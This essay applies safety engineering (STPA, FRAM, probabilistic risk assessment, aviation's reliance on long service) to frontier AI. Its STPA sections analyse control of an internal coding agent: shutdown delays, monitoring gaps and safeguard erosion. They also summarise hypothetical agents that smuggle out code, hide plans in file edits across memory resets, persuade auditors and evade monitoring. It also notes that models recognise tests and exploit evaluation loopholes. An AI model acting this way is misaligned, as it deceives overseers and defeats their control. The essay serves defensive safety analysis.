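# Applying safety engineering to AI without long operating experience

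## How safety engineering works and why AI tests it

Safety engineering is the discipline of keeping machines, and the organisations that run them, from causing serious harm. It developed around aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, and its practitioners rely partly on reasoning about designs and partly on lessons from past accidents. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is a new and awkward case because developers have to judge whether a system is safe with little experience of it in use, and some of the harms they worry about have never happened.

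### Hazards, losses and near misses

A pressure vessel is a closed tank that holds gas or liquid well above atmospheric pressure. On April 3, 2017, the bottom of a pressure vessel in the steam system at the Loy-Lange Box Company in St. Louis gave way. The explosion killed an employee nearby and threw the tank through the roof of a neighbouring business, where it killed three more people. The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) spent five years investigating, and its report, *Pressure Vessel Explosion at Loy-Lange Box Company* (2022), is detailed enough to illustrate most of the vocabulary of safety engineering.

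A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for a system regard as unacceptable. At Loy-Lange the loss was four deaths. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) also counts damaged property, leaked information and failed missions as losses. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss when outside conditions are bad enough. At Loy-Lange the hazard was a tank that could no longer hold its working pressure. The same rupture in an empty district might have hurt nobody. Engineers distinguish hazards from losses because they control only the hazards. In the handbook's example, the designers of a nuclear plant can prevent a release of radioactive material, but they cannot choose the wind direction or move the nearest city. Corrosion counts as a cause of the hazard rather than the hazard itself, because a bad weld could have brought the tank to the same state.

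Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adds the idea of tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in a given setting, and treats a system as safe once its risk falls below that level. A safe system therefore still carries some risk. The tolerable level also changes, and the Wright brothers accepted dangers that no airline could ask its passengers to accept today.

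A near miss is an event that could have caused a loss but did not, and Loy-Lange had several. The company knew about corrosion in the tank as early as 2004, and SecurityInformed, a trade outlet reporting the CSB's findings, counts at least three leaks from corrosion while the tank was in service. After a leak in 2012, a repair firm replaced most of the corroded bottom with new steel but left a ring of the old, thinned metal in place. According to an interim CSB update (2017), employees noticed another leak on Friday, March 31, 2017, and their photographs show water coming from at least two places in that ring, which failed the following Monday.

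All of this is operating experience, which is what people learn from a system in real use, including its failure-free hours, near misses and accidents. Loy-Lange had years of operating experience with its tank but learned little from it. The company had no inspection programme for the tank, and the city, which was responsible for inspecting pressure vessels, never inspected this one. The five years without an explosion after the 2012 repair were also operating experience in a sense, but the steel kept thinning throughout them.

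### The older methods of hazard analysis

Hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could become dangerous. Engineers carry it out before the system is used or while it is in use. Leveson (2026) writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that most of the tools for it are 50 to 70 years old. Four of them come up very often.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through a system part by part, list the ways each part can fail, and work out what each failure would do to the rest of the system. For a steam tank, the list might include a relief valve that sticks shut, a gauge that reads low and a weld that cracks.

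A fault tree runs in the opposite direction, from an unwanted event, such as a burst tank, back to the failures that could cause it. The analyst joins failures with "and" where several must happen together and with "or" where any one is enough.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a group of specialists takes each piece of equipment, notes what its designers intended it to do, and combines a quantity such as flow or pressure with a guideword such as "no" or "more". The University of Idaho's *HAZOP* describes these prompts as a way to stimulate the imagination while keeping the search complete. For "more pressure" in the steam tank, the group would look for every possible cause and then for the consequences.

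The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates risk numerically, to work out what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. For a reactor, the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* gives the frequency of accidents that damage the core as the first level of result. Suppose that the pressure in a tank surges once every ten years, that the relief valve sticks once in a thousand surges, and that the alarm fails to bring an operator in time one time in ten. The estimated frequency of a burst is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.00001 a year, which is one burst in 100,000 years. But this multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If scale from the same dirty water clogs both the valve and the gauge behind the alarm, a single fault disables both protections, and the true frequency is many times higher.

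With all four methods, analysts trace accidents mainly to parts that fail or to conditions that depart from the design. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a tank. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank ruptures under its operating pressure, and fragments injure people. The Loy-Lange accident followed almost the same chain of events. Engineers prevent such an accident by breaking the chain with thicker steel, a lining, a relief valve or a barrier around the tank.

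A chemical reactor exploded at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands in 2014 even though, as Leveson stresses, the protective devices all worked as their designers intended. Operators were restarting the plant after a stop to replace the catalyst, the pellets that speed up the reaction. They warmed the reactor with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone involved believed could not react with the pellets. It did react, and gas built up. An automatic protection system then closed the line to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, because liquid must not get into the flare. Closing the line also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it. The explosion resulted from the way the protective devices acted together and from the mistaken belief about the chemistry.

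Leveson developed a competing method, so she has an interest in this argument, and she accepts that failing parts still cause accidents. A good HAZOP team might have asked what would happen if gas had no way out. But checking the plant's parts for one that might break would not have revealed this accident.

### Learning before the event and after it

Moerdijk also shows the two ways engineers learn that something is dangerous. They can reason about a design before anyone uses it, and they can correct it after something has gone wrong. Shell's early tests had shown that the original catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but nobody repeated them as the catalyst's composition changed over the years. Experience could have exposed the error before the explosion at Moerdijk, because the changed catalyst had already led to similar incidents at other Shell installations, where special conditions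 prevented an explosion.

Aviation is a plainer case of fixing a problem after it has caused harm. In the earlier days of flying, pilots sometimes forgot to lower the landing gear and were then likely to crash on the runway. Manufacturers eventually installed systems to warn them, but Higgins writes in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* that the industry learned this lesson "only after accidents". Higgins, who studies air safety, considers this a very harmful way to learn. Anyone could have guessed that a busy pilot might forget a lever, but the crashes proved that it happened often enough to need an alarm.

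Analysis done before a system is used still draws on somebody's earlier operating experience, so the two sources are not fully separate. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, HAZOP spread through the chemical industry after an explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people. The ministry's guidance also asks for a HAZOP team with substantial experience of the system or design under study. The failure rates in a probabilistic risk assessment come largely from records of similar valves, pumps and gauges in service. Without such experience, engineers lose a way to check their analysis and some of the information that goes into it.

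### What is different about frontier AI

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Most current models learn to do this from data. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by using tools and taking actions, for instance on the web or in a computer's files, with little or no human oversight. Reinforcement learning means training a model by rewarding the outputs developers want and penalising those they do not. These definitions follow the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts.

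Ordinary software was already hard to analyse with the older methods. Code does not wear out, and Leveson argues that it usually contributes to accidents by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation they had not thought through. But engineers can read the code and compare it with a written requirement. A frontier model's behaviour comes instead from training, which adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and the score measures only part of what the developers want. Researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, or which of those numbers produce a given behaviour. An engineer doing an FMEA therefore has no list of parts with known jobs, and a HAZOP team has no design intention for each part from which to identify deviations.

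Bengio and colleagues describe safeguards that fail unexpectedly when a user writes in a language that was rare in the training data, or simply puts a harmful request into the past tense. The National Academies note that an error rate of 5 per cent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while software standards for critical subsystems refer to failure rates below one in a billion. The first figure is a rate per image and the second is normally a rate per hour of operation, but the gap is so wide that this difference matters little.

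Testing closes less of this gap for AI than for a steel tank. An inspector can fill a tank beyond its working pressure and trust that the metal will behave in service as it did in the test. That trust is weaker with AI models. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release.

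AI systems also change quickly. Loy-Lange ran the same tank for at least thirteen years, whereas the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, and developers replace their leading models within months. At the start of 2026, agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before, and they have gone well past that since. A year without accidents on an older model is limited evidence that its successor is safe, because the successor routinely does much that the older model could not attempt. Developers also alter systems already in use, by training them further or connecting them to new tools and data sources. At Moerdijk, even a slow change in the catalyst was enough to make an old test result misleading.

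At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. Harms such as scams and fraud are well documented, though systematic data on their frequency and severity remain thin. But there is little experience relevant to the worst losses that people fear. One of these is a loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. No such loss has occurred, so there is no accident record to study and no frequency to calculate. Specialists disagree about how severe the risks may become. If the more worried among them are right, safeguards cannot be developed the way landing-gear warnings were, because that approach depends on surviving the first few accidents and having time to add the safeguards afterward.

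### Can analysis take the place of experience?

Researchers have begun to adapt methods from older industries to AI, including probabilistic risk assessment. There are five competing views on whether such analysis can substitute for the operating experience that AI lacks.

Leveson and other supporters of Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe control rather than broken parts, hold that engineers can find hazards by analysis before a system operates, including many that they used to discover only in service. Others disagree, crediting the extreme safety of airliners to long service with designs that change very little. Some of the people most worried about advanced AI argue that certain losses would leave no second attempt, so developers need to understand a system deeply before they first run it. Supporters of staged release would expand a system's use in steps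 and correct the faults they find at each one. Others would combine analysis and operating evidence in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

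## The view that hazards can be found by analysis before operation

The claim that engineers can find hazards before a system runs depends on a theory of what causes accidents. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who has worked on safety for more than 40 years, calls her theory the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, or STAMP. It treats an accident as a failure of control, meaning that whatever was supposed to keep the system within safe limits did not. A part may have broken, or every part may have worked while a program, an operator or a manager gave the wrong command or gave the right one too late.

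Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that had to shut off its descent engines as soon as it touched the ground. Sensitive sensors in its legs signalled the landing to the software. By their account, the legs also set off the sensors when they unfolded. This was normal, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements, so the software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors, software and engines all worked as designed.

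Leveson describes safety as an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how parts interact and engineers cannot determine it by studying each part alone. Part-by-part analysis, such as an FMEA, works well if each part behaves the same alone as in the whole system and the parts affect each other only in simple, known ways. Leveson accepts that these assumptions were close enough to true for older electromechanical machines, but she thinks they fail for systems full of software, which lets engineers connect far more things in far more ways.

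The basic unit of STAMP is a control loop, in which a controller sends commands to a process and gets feedback about the results. The controller can be a person, a program or a whole organisation. It chooses commands using a process model, Leveson's term for its picture of the process's current state. If the model is wrong, a sensible command can be dangerous. A flight simulator at the University of Graz had a loop with missing feedback. Its brake pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software left this out, so pilots pressed the pedals harder and longer than necessary. The best remedy was to add the dip to the software rather than change the pedals.

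Such loops exist on paper long before anyone builds the system, because designers have to decide early who may give which commands and on what information. Analysts can therefore examine them in advance. According to Surfing Complexity's *safe by design* (2020), a blog post about her talks at an MIT workshop, Leveson goes further and holds that accidents always trace back to design errors, because a sound design would have included controls that removed or reduced the hazard. This makes the design the right place to search, but analysts may still not recognise the error. The Mars error, for example, is easy to see now because everyone knows which signal mattered.

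### Why Leveson avoids probabilities

Leveson rejects probabilistic risk assessment for new kinds of failure. She argues in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* that historical data describe only the past. People usually create a new system because existing ones no longer suffice, so it differs from the systems that produced the data. Even if a system's design stays the same, its uses and surroundings almost always change, and systems tend to drift towards higher risk.

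Leveson and Thomas add that the arithmetic treats failures as random events with a stable pattern, which is roughly true of metal fatigue but not of software or people. A program with a design error goes wrong whenever the triggering situation arises, so its failure rate depends on how often that happens, which nobody knows for a new system. They also describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

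One bad estimate does not discredit all the others. If thousands of identical valves have long service records, their failure rate is useful, so Leveson's argument has little force there and much more where no record exists. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) contrast two AI risks in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. For cyberattacks that use AI, analysts have a standard list of the steps in an attack and decades of data about attackers, and the research organisation SaferAI has built numerical estimates from both. For a loss of control over AI, analysts have no agreed list of steps and no past catastrophe to count. Tests of how inclined a model is to misbehave are too immature to supply the missing figures.

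But leaving out probabilities makes hazards harder to prioritize. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the results of an analysis by the losses they could cause. Two hazards that could each kill people then look equally urgent, even if one is a thousand times more likely. A company with limited staff still has to choose between them, and it will use a rough sense of likelihood even if no one writes down a number.

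### The four steps of STPA

STPA is the method Leveson built on this theory. Analysts begin by agreeing on the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten hazards. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in them, because "the aircraft is in an unsafe state" doesn't specify what to prevent, while "the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" does. The analysts then reverse each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "the aircraft must keep its distance from objects on the ground". They add constraints for what must happen if it gets too close anyway. The constraints don't specify a technical solution, so that nobody settles on a particular device too early.

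In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a map of who or what controls a system, by which actions, and with what feedback. For an aircraft's brakes, the flight crew sits above an automatic brake controller, which sits above the brakes. Each controller's responsibilities determine what information it needs. If the automatic controller has to pulse the brakes during a skid, it must be able to detect the skid, so it needs the wheel speed. Sometimes the drawing alone reveals a fault, such as two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same part.

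In the third step, the analysts ask four questions about every command: could it create a hazard if the controller does not give it, if the controller does give it, if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long? If any answer is yes, they record an unsafe control action, together with the context that makes it unsafe. For example, braking is essential after landing but dangerous late in a take-off, once the aircraft is going too fast to stop on the runway.

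Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur or how a safe command could fail to take effect. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft landing on a very wet runway. Its software blocked reverse thrust, which slows a plane after touchdown, until signs such as wheel spin showed that the plane was on the ground. The wheels skimmed over the water, so the software kept reverse thrust blocked, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. An analyst who had written down that scenario during the design could have required a way to detect landings that also works on wet runways. STPA is meant to produce requirements like this one while they are still inexpensive to meet.

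### A coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues apply the method to a composite company that develops frontier AI and uses an AI agent to write code for its own systems. They based the company on regulations and on documents published mainly by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It has substantial safeguards. Automated monitors check records of the agent's work, staff review its code before adding it to the shared codebase, and at least some agents run in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. The researchers examine whether serious risks remain despite these safeguards.

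Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes to the company's code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. This definition covers less extreme cases than the one Bengio and colleagues use, in which nobody has a clear way to regain control.

The analysis lists six losses, including the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or codebase, and eight hazards. One hazard is that the safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. This could happen if a company designed its monitoring for an agent that works for ten minutes at a time and then installed one that works all day. The constraint is that safeguards must match or exceed the model's actual capabilities at all times. If they fall behind, the company must detect the mismatch and either strengthen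 the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover. If harm has already followed, the company must halt the model, audit everything it did while the safeguards were inadequate, and repair the damage. It may restart the model only after checking the safeguards against the capabilities the model has shown.

The control structure has three controllers above the codebase. A safety and security team can shut down a running copy of the agent or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. A software engineer gives the agent its tasks through a chat window, sets its permissions and can also shut it down. The agent writes code and runs commands, so it controls the codebase and is itself controlled by people. Feedback about what has happened flows back up.

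Carlucci and colleagues then asked the four questions about each command, including the safety team's shutdown command. The team might fail to give it while the agent is producing harmful output. The team might also shut down an agent that is working normally, and after a few such false alarms, others may be slower to act on a real one. Carlucci and colleagues recorded no hazard from the command's duration. They went furthest in analyzing a command that comes too late, after the agent has already produced something harmful.

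A competent team could respond too late for several reasons. In one loss scenario, the team recognises the problem and knows what to do, but the company's procedure for approving a shutdown takes too long. In another, a warning in the monitoring system is delayed in a queue or lost before it reaches anyone who can act. A warning can also go unnoticed among routine data, or automated systems may already have picked up the harmful code and passed it on.

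Such delays are plausible. OpenAI has reported a delay of about 30 minutes before review, which is long enough for an agent to change a lot of code. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also describe monitoring that takes place after a session has ended.

Given this delay, the original constraint means that safeguards that take half an hour to respond are adequate only for an agent that can do little damage in half an hour. If a new model can do more damage in that time, the company has to shorten the delay or limit the model. One way to do this, based on another constraint in the analysis, is to slow the agent down or hold back its output until the overseers catch up. A natural requirement to address the slow approval procedure would be to let whoever is on duty shut down an agent without asking permission first.

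It is obvious without a formal method that a late alarm is of little use. The analysis is more useful for linking this general point to a specific team and command, and to a condition that somebody can check. Tests of the model alone would not have revealed the problem, because the delay comes from the company's procedures.

### Missing controllers and gradual erosion

The control structure for the coding agent involves a lot of guesswork because public documents describe only part of how an AI company is run. To find what the documents leave open, Carlucci and colleagues used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method for finding gaps in an early description of how an organisation intends to operate a system. They wrote such a description from developers' safety frameworks, risk reports and the law, broke it down into 21 control relationships, and found about 50 gaps and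 inconsistencies.

The documents are fairly detailed about monitoring and enforcement. Most of the gaps there are about whether a safeguard is sufficient, for example whether human reviewers have time for the volume of code that agents produce. The documents are much vaguer about who is in charge. Carlucci and colleagues found four control actions with no named controller:

- maintaining the policy on what the model may access
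- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing quarterly summaries of it
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires the risk assessments, summaries and incident reports, so outsiders could reasonably expect to learn who is responsible for them. The documents also describe mechanisms that enforce rules on the agent, such as a list of permitted commands, without identifying who writes the rules. Because code reviewers look at one change at a time, a long series of small, reasonable exceptions could loosen the rules a great deal without anyone examining their combined effect.

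An executive in charge of safety can approve temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete. According to Carlucci and colleagues' list, the same executive makes general decisions about scaling, including whether to restrict the scope of deployment. However, the documents name no one with the authority to pull back a model that is already in use. Carlucci and colleagues stress that their findings concern published documents, and that companies may have people in these roles without disclosing it.

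A company could fill every one of these gaps and still lose control slowly. To study that possibility, Carlucci and colleagues used safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). The analyst describes work as linked activities and asks what happens when several of them vary within their normal range at the same time. The team identified four ways safeguards could erode without any of them failing outright.

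The most general hazard is drift. Staff grant exceptions, delete alarm rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements as the number of code changes grows. Each decision makes sense on its own, but they all respond to the same pressures and weaken control, until safeguards that should back each other up miss the same problems. A model upgrade can suddenly create a gap in monitoring, because staff tuned the monitors to the old model. Over months, reviewers can come to judge the agent's work against its own earlier code, tests and documentation. The agent's explanations can also mislead, because a reviewer who reads one alongside the code tends to check whether the two agree instead of judging the code independently.

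Leveson would probably object to the use of FRAM, since *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) calls Hollnagel's wider approach to safety "a giant step backward" and groups FRAM with the chain-of-events models she wants to replace. But she accepts the danger that the analysis points to, because she also holds that systems drift towards higher risk. A more serious problem is that FRAM is intended for studying work as people actually do it, and Carlucci and colleagues had only documents. FRAM also assumes that everyone involved is doing their best, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately adapts its behaviour to escape monitoring.

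The four patterns are therefore hypotheses. Carlucci and colleagues propose testing them with figures such as the time from alert to intervention and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. None of these figures exists until the system is in use, so at this point a company can use an analysis made before operation only to decide what to measure later.

### Other STPA studies of AI

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, considers an AI agent that helps with research inside a company and may be trying to smuggle out the company's code. The company guards against this with monitors, a human auditor and resets of the agent's memory. Mylius finds that the agent could carry a plan across resets by leaving itself notes in small changes to ordinary files. It could also persuade the auditor to approve suspicious work, especially if it always deals with the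 same auditor. Even if the company detected an attempted theft, it could delay the shutdown because managers want an important project finished.

Mylius traces a late shutdown to commercial pressure, and Carlucci and colleagues trace one to slow procedures and delayed warnings. This agreement mildly supports the method, but the two studies are not independent, because Carlucci and colleagues cite Mylius's analysis and thank Mylius for comments. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA has outperformed older methods in comparisons, but Mylius's study does not compare methods or claim that only STPA could have produced these scenarios. A good workshop of security experts might have thought of several of them.

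Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, take a more general approach. They ask how each element of a control loop could fail when AI is involved, including the controller's decision rules, its model of the process, the sensors and the means of carrying out commands. They offer these questions as a guide for analysts and try them out on the example of an intelligence agency that monitors chats with AI agents.

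Their framework covers only a simple loop in ordinary operation. It does not yet fully address systems with several AI agents, systems that modify their own training, or systems with no single controller. It also leaves aside alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people intend. Much of the concern about losing control of advanced AI involves these cases. Barrett and colleagues call it an open question whether the framework could apply to AI with general abilities at or above human level.

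This is still a small field, and Fillingham co-wrote both the Barrett and the Carlucci papers, but interest in STPA is wider. SAE International, an engineering standards body, published a standard for the method in 2025, and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University has presented it in a webcast as a way to analyse AI systems (SEI, 2026).

### Where the view is weakest

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that another competent team analysing the same company from the same documents would plausibly find a different set of hazards, because deciding where the system ends and what counts as a controller takes judgement. Their own example supports this, since they link the late shutdown to three hazards, including mismatched safeguards, but not to the hazard of an agent that works faster than its overseers can detect and intervene, which seems to fit at least as well. They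 also used a language model to draft about 250 loss scenarios and another copy of it to sort them into broader types. They checked the output but warn that this help may have affected which scenarios received attention.

Supporters reply that STPA records each judgement, so a second team can see where it disagrees. Mylius adds that expert judgement may be the most appropriate basis when data are scarce and the stakes are severe, because numerical methods can break down for unprecedented events. These are good reasons to prefer STPA to an unrecorded discussion or a made-up probability, but they do not help a company decide which of two competing analyses to trust.

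A team also cannot show that its analysis is complete, and Leveson agrees. Surfing Complexity's *All we can do is find problems* (2020), which reports another of her talks, quotes a slide on which she states that hazard analysis by any method can find problems but cannot prove that there are none. Using it to prove a system safe is therefore a mistake. Leveson also writes that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed that everything could be foreseen, but she claims that a structured search finds more than an unstructured one.

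The four questions make the search thorough for the commands in the diagram, but they help much less in finding a controller that the analysts left out. In one of Leveson and Thomas's own examples, a car rental company on the coast of Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Customers took the cars onto ferries, the motion of the ships set off the devices, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. Leveson and Thomas use the story to show that things can go badly wrong without a failed part. But an analyst working for the ferries would have had little reason to include a rental company's anti-theft device in the control structure.

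STPA also needs facts that AI developers rarely publish. Carlucci and colleagues found this less of an obstacle than they had feared, because public documents gave them enough to build a plausible control structure. But they could not confirm that any of the hazards they identified exists in a real company. They recommend that developers do the analysis themselves, with full access, and that auditors receive detailed operating data in confidence while the public sees summaries. The analysis need not take much staff time. Mylius cites a pilot at Google that took two engineers five months of part-time work.

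Access would settle questions about the design that a developer can answer before the agent runs, such as who may shut it down and how many approvals that takes. But the analysis also depends on how carefully reviewers will read their hundredth code change of the week and how many alarms will be false, which nobody can know without the operating experience that the analysis is meant to replace.

Analysts also have no written requirements to examine, because a model's behaviour comes from training. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, favour systems methods but ask whether STAMP needs changes to deal with this. They describe a model that allocated care to high-risk patients, using past health-care costs as a measure of illness. Far less is spent on the care of Black patients in the US than on that of others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their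 needs. Its developers had been concerned about bias but did not see that their chosen measure concealed it.

STPA's supporters answer that an analyst does not have to understand the inside of the model. The safety constraints apply to the whole system, so the analyst can suppose that the model gives a harmful command and ask what else would prevent the loss. Leveson and Thomas treat human operators in much the same way, since a pilot has no specification either. An analyst can also study how the developers produced the model. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA to cover the development of AI systems as well as their operation. An analyst using this approach on the health-care model might have asked who was responsible for checking that costs reflected need.

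This answer is most convincing when the safeguards are clearly stronger than the model. An analyst can list everything a limited agent is able to do in a secure sandbox, but has to guess how a highly capable agent might get around the sandbox, and the list of possible ways has no obvious end. The constraint in the coding-agent example has the same problem, because it requires safeguards that match the model's actual capabilities, which STPA has no way to measure. Mylius proposes using model evaluation results as an input, so anything the evaluations miss will also be missing from the analysis.

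An analysis can also do harm, for example by leading a company to pile up safeguards. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are normal in complex systems, and on that view every added control makes the system more complex and gives it more ways to fail. Leveson responds, and Kroll and colleagues agree, that a new control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model. Redesigning the system to remove the hazard is better still, because it reduces both risk and complexity.

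Kroll and colleagues also warn that people may mistake a passed analysis for a safe system. An analysis is valid only within the boundaries the analysts set, and they think this mistake becomes more dangerous as the analysis becomes more detailed. Organisations in other fields have kept up audits and documentation as rituals that did little to reduce risk. An AI company in a hurry to release a model could easily do the same with a long list of hazards and constraints. Leveson's rule that hazard analysis must never serve as proof of safety is the right defence, but it only works if managers and regulators follow it. None of STPA's four steps requires analysts to estimate how much they may have missed.

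## The view that extreme safety comes from long service with stable designs

John Downer, who studies technology and risk at the University of Bristol, doubts that anyone can find enough hazards in advance when a system has to be almost perfectly reliable. His main example is the airliner, which many people would take as evidence against this view. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), he argues that regulators' calculations about new airliners cannot work in principle, then tries to explain why they work so well in practice. He concludes that airliners became safe because the industry flew them for decades, investigated what went wrong and changed their design very little.

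### Why tests should not be enough

An army can learn how reliable a rifle is by counting how often rifles of that type have jammed. Aviation regulators have to judge a new airliner before it carries passengers, so they cannot wait to count crashes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects each safety-critical system to average at least a billion flight hours between failures. A single test unit would have to run for more than 114,000 years to show this, so engineers cannot get the figure from tests alone.

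They rely instead on redundancy, which means fitting spare parts that can take over if the first one fails. If two independent pumps each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given period, the chance of both failing is 1 in 100 million, so fairly modest tests of each pump can support a very low estimate for the pair.

A shared cause of failure makes the calculation wrong, as with the valve and the gauge on a steam tank. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a British Airways Boeing 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982 after flying through volcanic ash. The engines restarted once the aircraft had dropped out of the cloud. The industry had thought such a failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault. In 1996, the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 shut down on its first flight because its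 software had produced a number too big to handle. The backup computer was identical, so it shut down too.

Tests of a single part face what philosophers call the problem of relevance. A test predicts performance in service only if it resembles service in every way that matters. The list of things that might matter is endless, and testers can control only the ones they think of. The FAA, for example, checks whether engines can survive bird strikes by firing freshly killed birds into them from a cannon. It avoids thawed birds because they have lost moisture, but engineers still argue about the right species, number and speed.

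These arguments matter much more for a claim about a billion hours than for a claim that an engine can survive most birds. Downer explains why in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. To build a system that fails once in 10,000 hours, engineers have to understand what could happen to it in 10,000 hours. For 100,000 hours, they also have to anticipate conditions that are ten times rarer, and each further tenfold increase adds rarer conditions still. Long before a billion hours, they are dealing with combinations of weather, wear and manufacturing flaws that nobody has thought to test.

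On this reasoning, airliners should fail far more often than their makers predict, but they don't. Downer cites a calculation from the 1990s that someone who took a random flight every day would need 19,000 years to have a better-than-even chance of dying in a crash. That is about a one-in-ten-million chance of death per flight, and technical failures account for only a small share of crashes.

### How airliners became so reliable

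Downer argues that the FAA really relies on how earlier aircraft have performed, not on the tests and calculations in its paperwork. In effect, it satisfies itself that the changes will do no harm and assumes that the new aircraft will be about as reliable as the old ones. This is much closer to counting failures in a familiar machine than to predicting how an unknown one will behave.

That explains how regulators can predict an airliner's reliability, but not how manufacturers achieved it. They did so partly through what the historian Edward Constant calls recursive practice, in which engineers investigate failures and near misses and use the findings to improve the design. For example, when a de Havilland Comet, an early British jet airliner, broke up over the sea, investigators could not work out why. A second Comet was lost within four months, in 1954, and this time they traced the cause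 to metal fatigue. The cabin's square windows had concentrated stress at their corners, which the manufacturer had not discovered in its pressure tests, and airliners have had oval windows ever since.

The lesson about windows remained useful because later airliners were still pressurised metal tubes. Downer uses the term "design stability" for the practice of changing a design so little that experience with earlier versions still applies. Manufacturers have been refining the same basic airliner for almost 70 years. Two of the biggest recent innovations were fly-by-wire, in which computers send the pilot's commands to the control surfaces electrically, and composite materials, which are lighter than aluminium. Both promised large fuel savings, but manufacturers waited to adopt them until military aircraft had used them for decades.

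Military aircraft are far less reliable than airliners because air forces accept more risk in return for an advantage in combat. They have therefore served as an unofficial test programme for civil aviation. Airline passengers avoided much of the danger of new technology because military crews had already faced it.

Downer thinks that experience, investigation and stability achieve little separately. If airlines flew millions of flights but nobody investigated the crashes, engineers would know the accident rate but not how to lower it. If engineers investigated diligently but had few flights to study, they would miss the errors that show up only in rare conditions. And if the design changed too much, old lessons would stop applying, because many of them are specific, such as how metal cracks around a certain pattern of rivets in damp, salty air. Regulators who only want to predict reliability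 do not need all three, because an aircraft that nobody ever improved could still have a well-known crash rate.

### Epistemic accidents

Downer's most detailed case is an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot section of its cabin roof at 24,000 feet over Hawaii in April 1988. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the plane. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) asks why years of testing had given no warning.

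Boeing had divided the aircraft's skin into small panels edged with straps, which were supposed to stop a tear before it exceeded 40 inches. Its engineers expected the worst tears to come from a broken engine blade, so they drove 15-inch blades into a pressurised section of fuselage, and the straps worked. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number they expected in an aircraft's lifetime, and found no major cracks.

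The test fuselage was new, dry and properly bonded. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had operated in warm sea air and had poorly bonded joints that let in salt water. Tiny cracks formed beside a row of its rivets and suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to stop.

Downer calls this an epistemic accident, meaning one caused by a technical belief that experts had good reasons to hold but that turns out to be false. He contrasts it with Perrow's "normal accidents", in which several small faults combine unpredictably. The same combination is unlikely to happen twice, so investigators learn little from it. An epistemic accident is likely to happen again because the same false belief has shaped every aircraft of that type, which also means that one good investigation can prevent many accidents. Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more common in innovative designs, where engineers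 have less experience to correct their beliefs.

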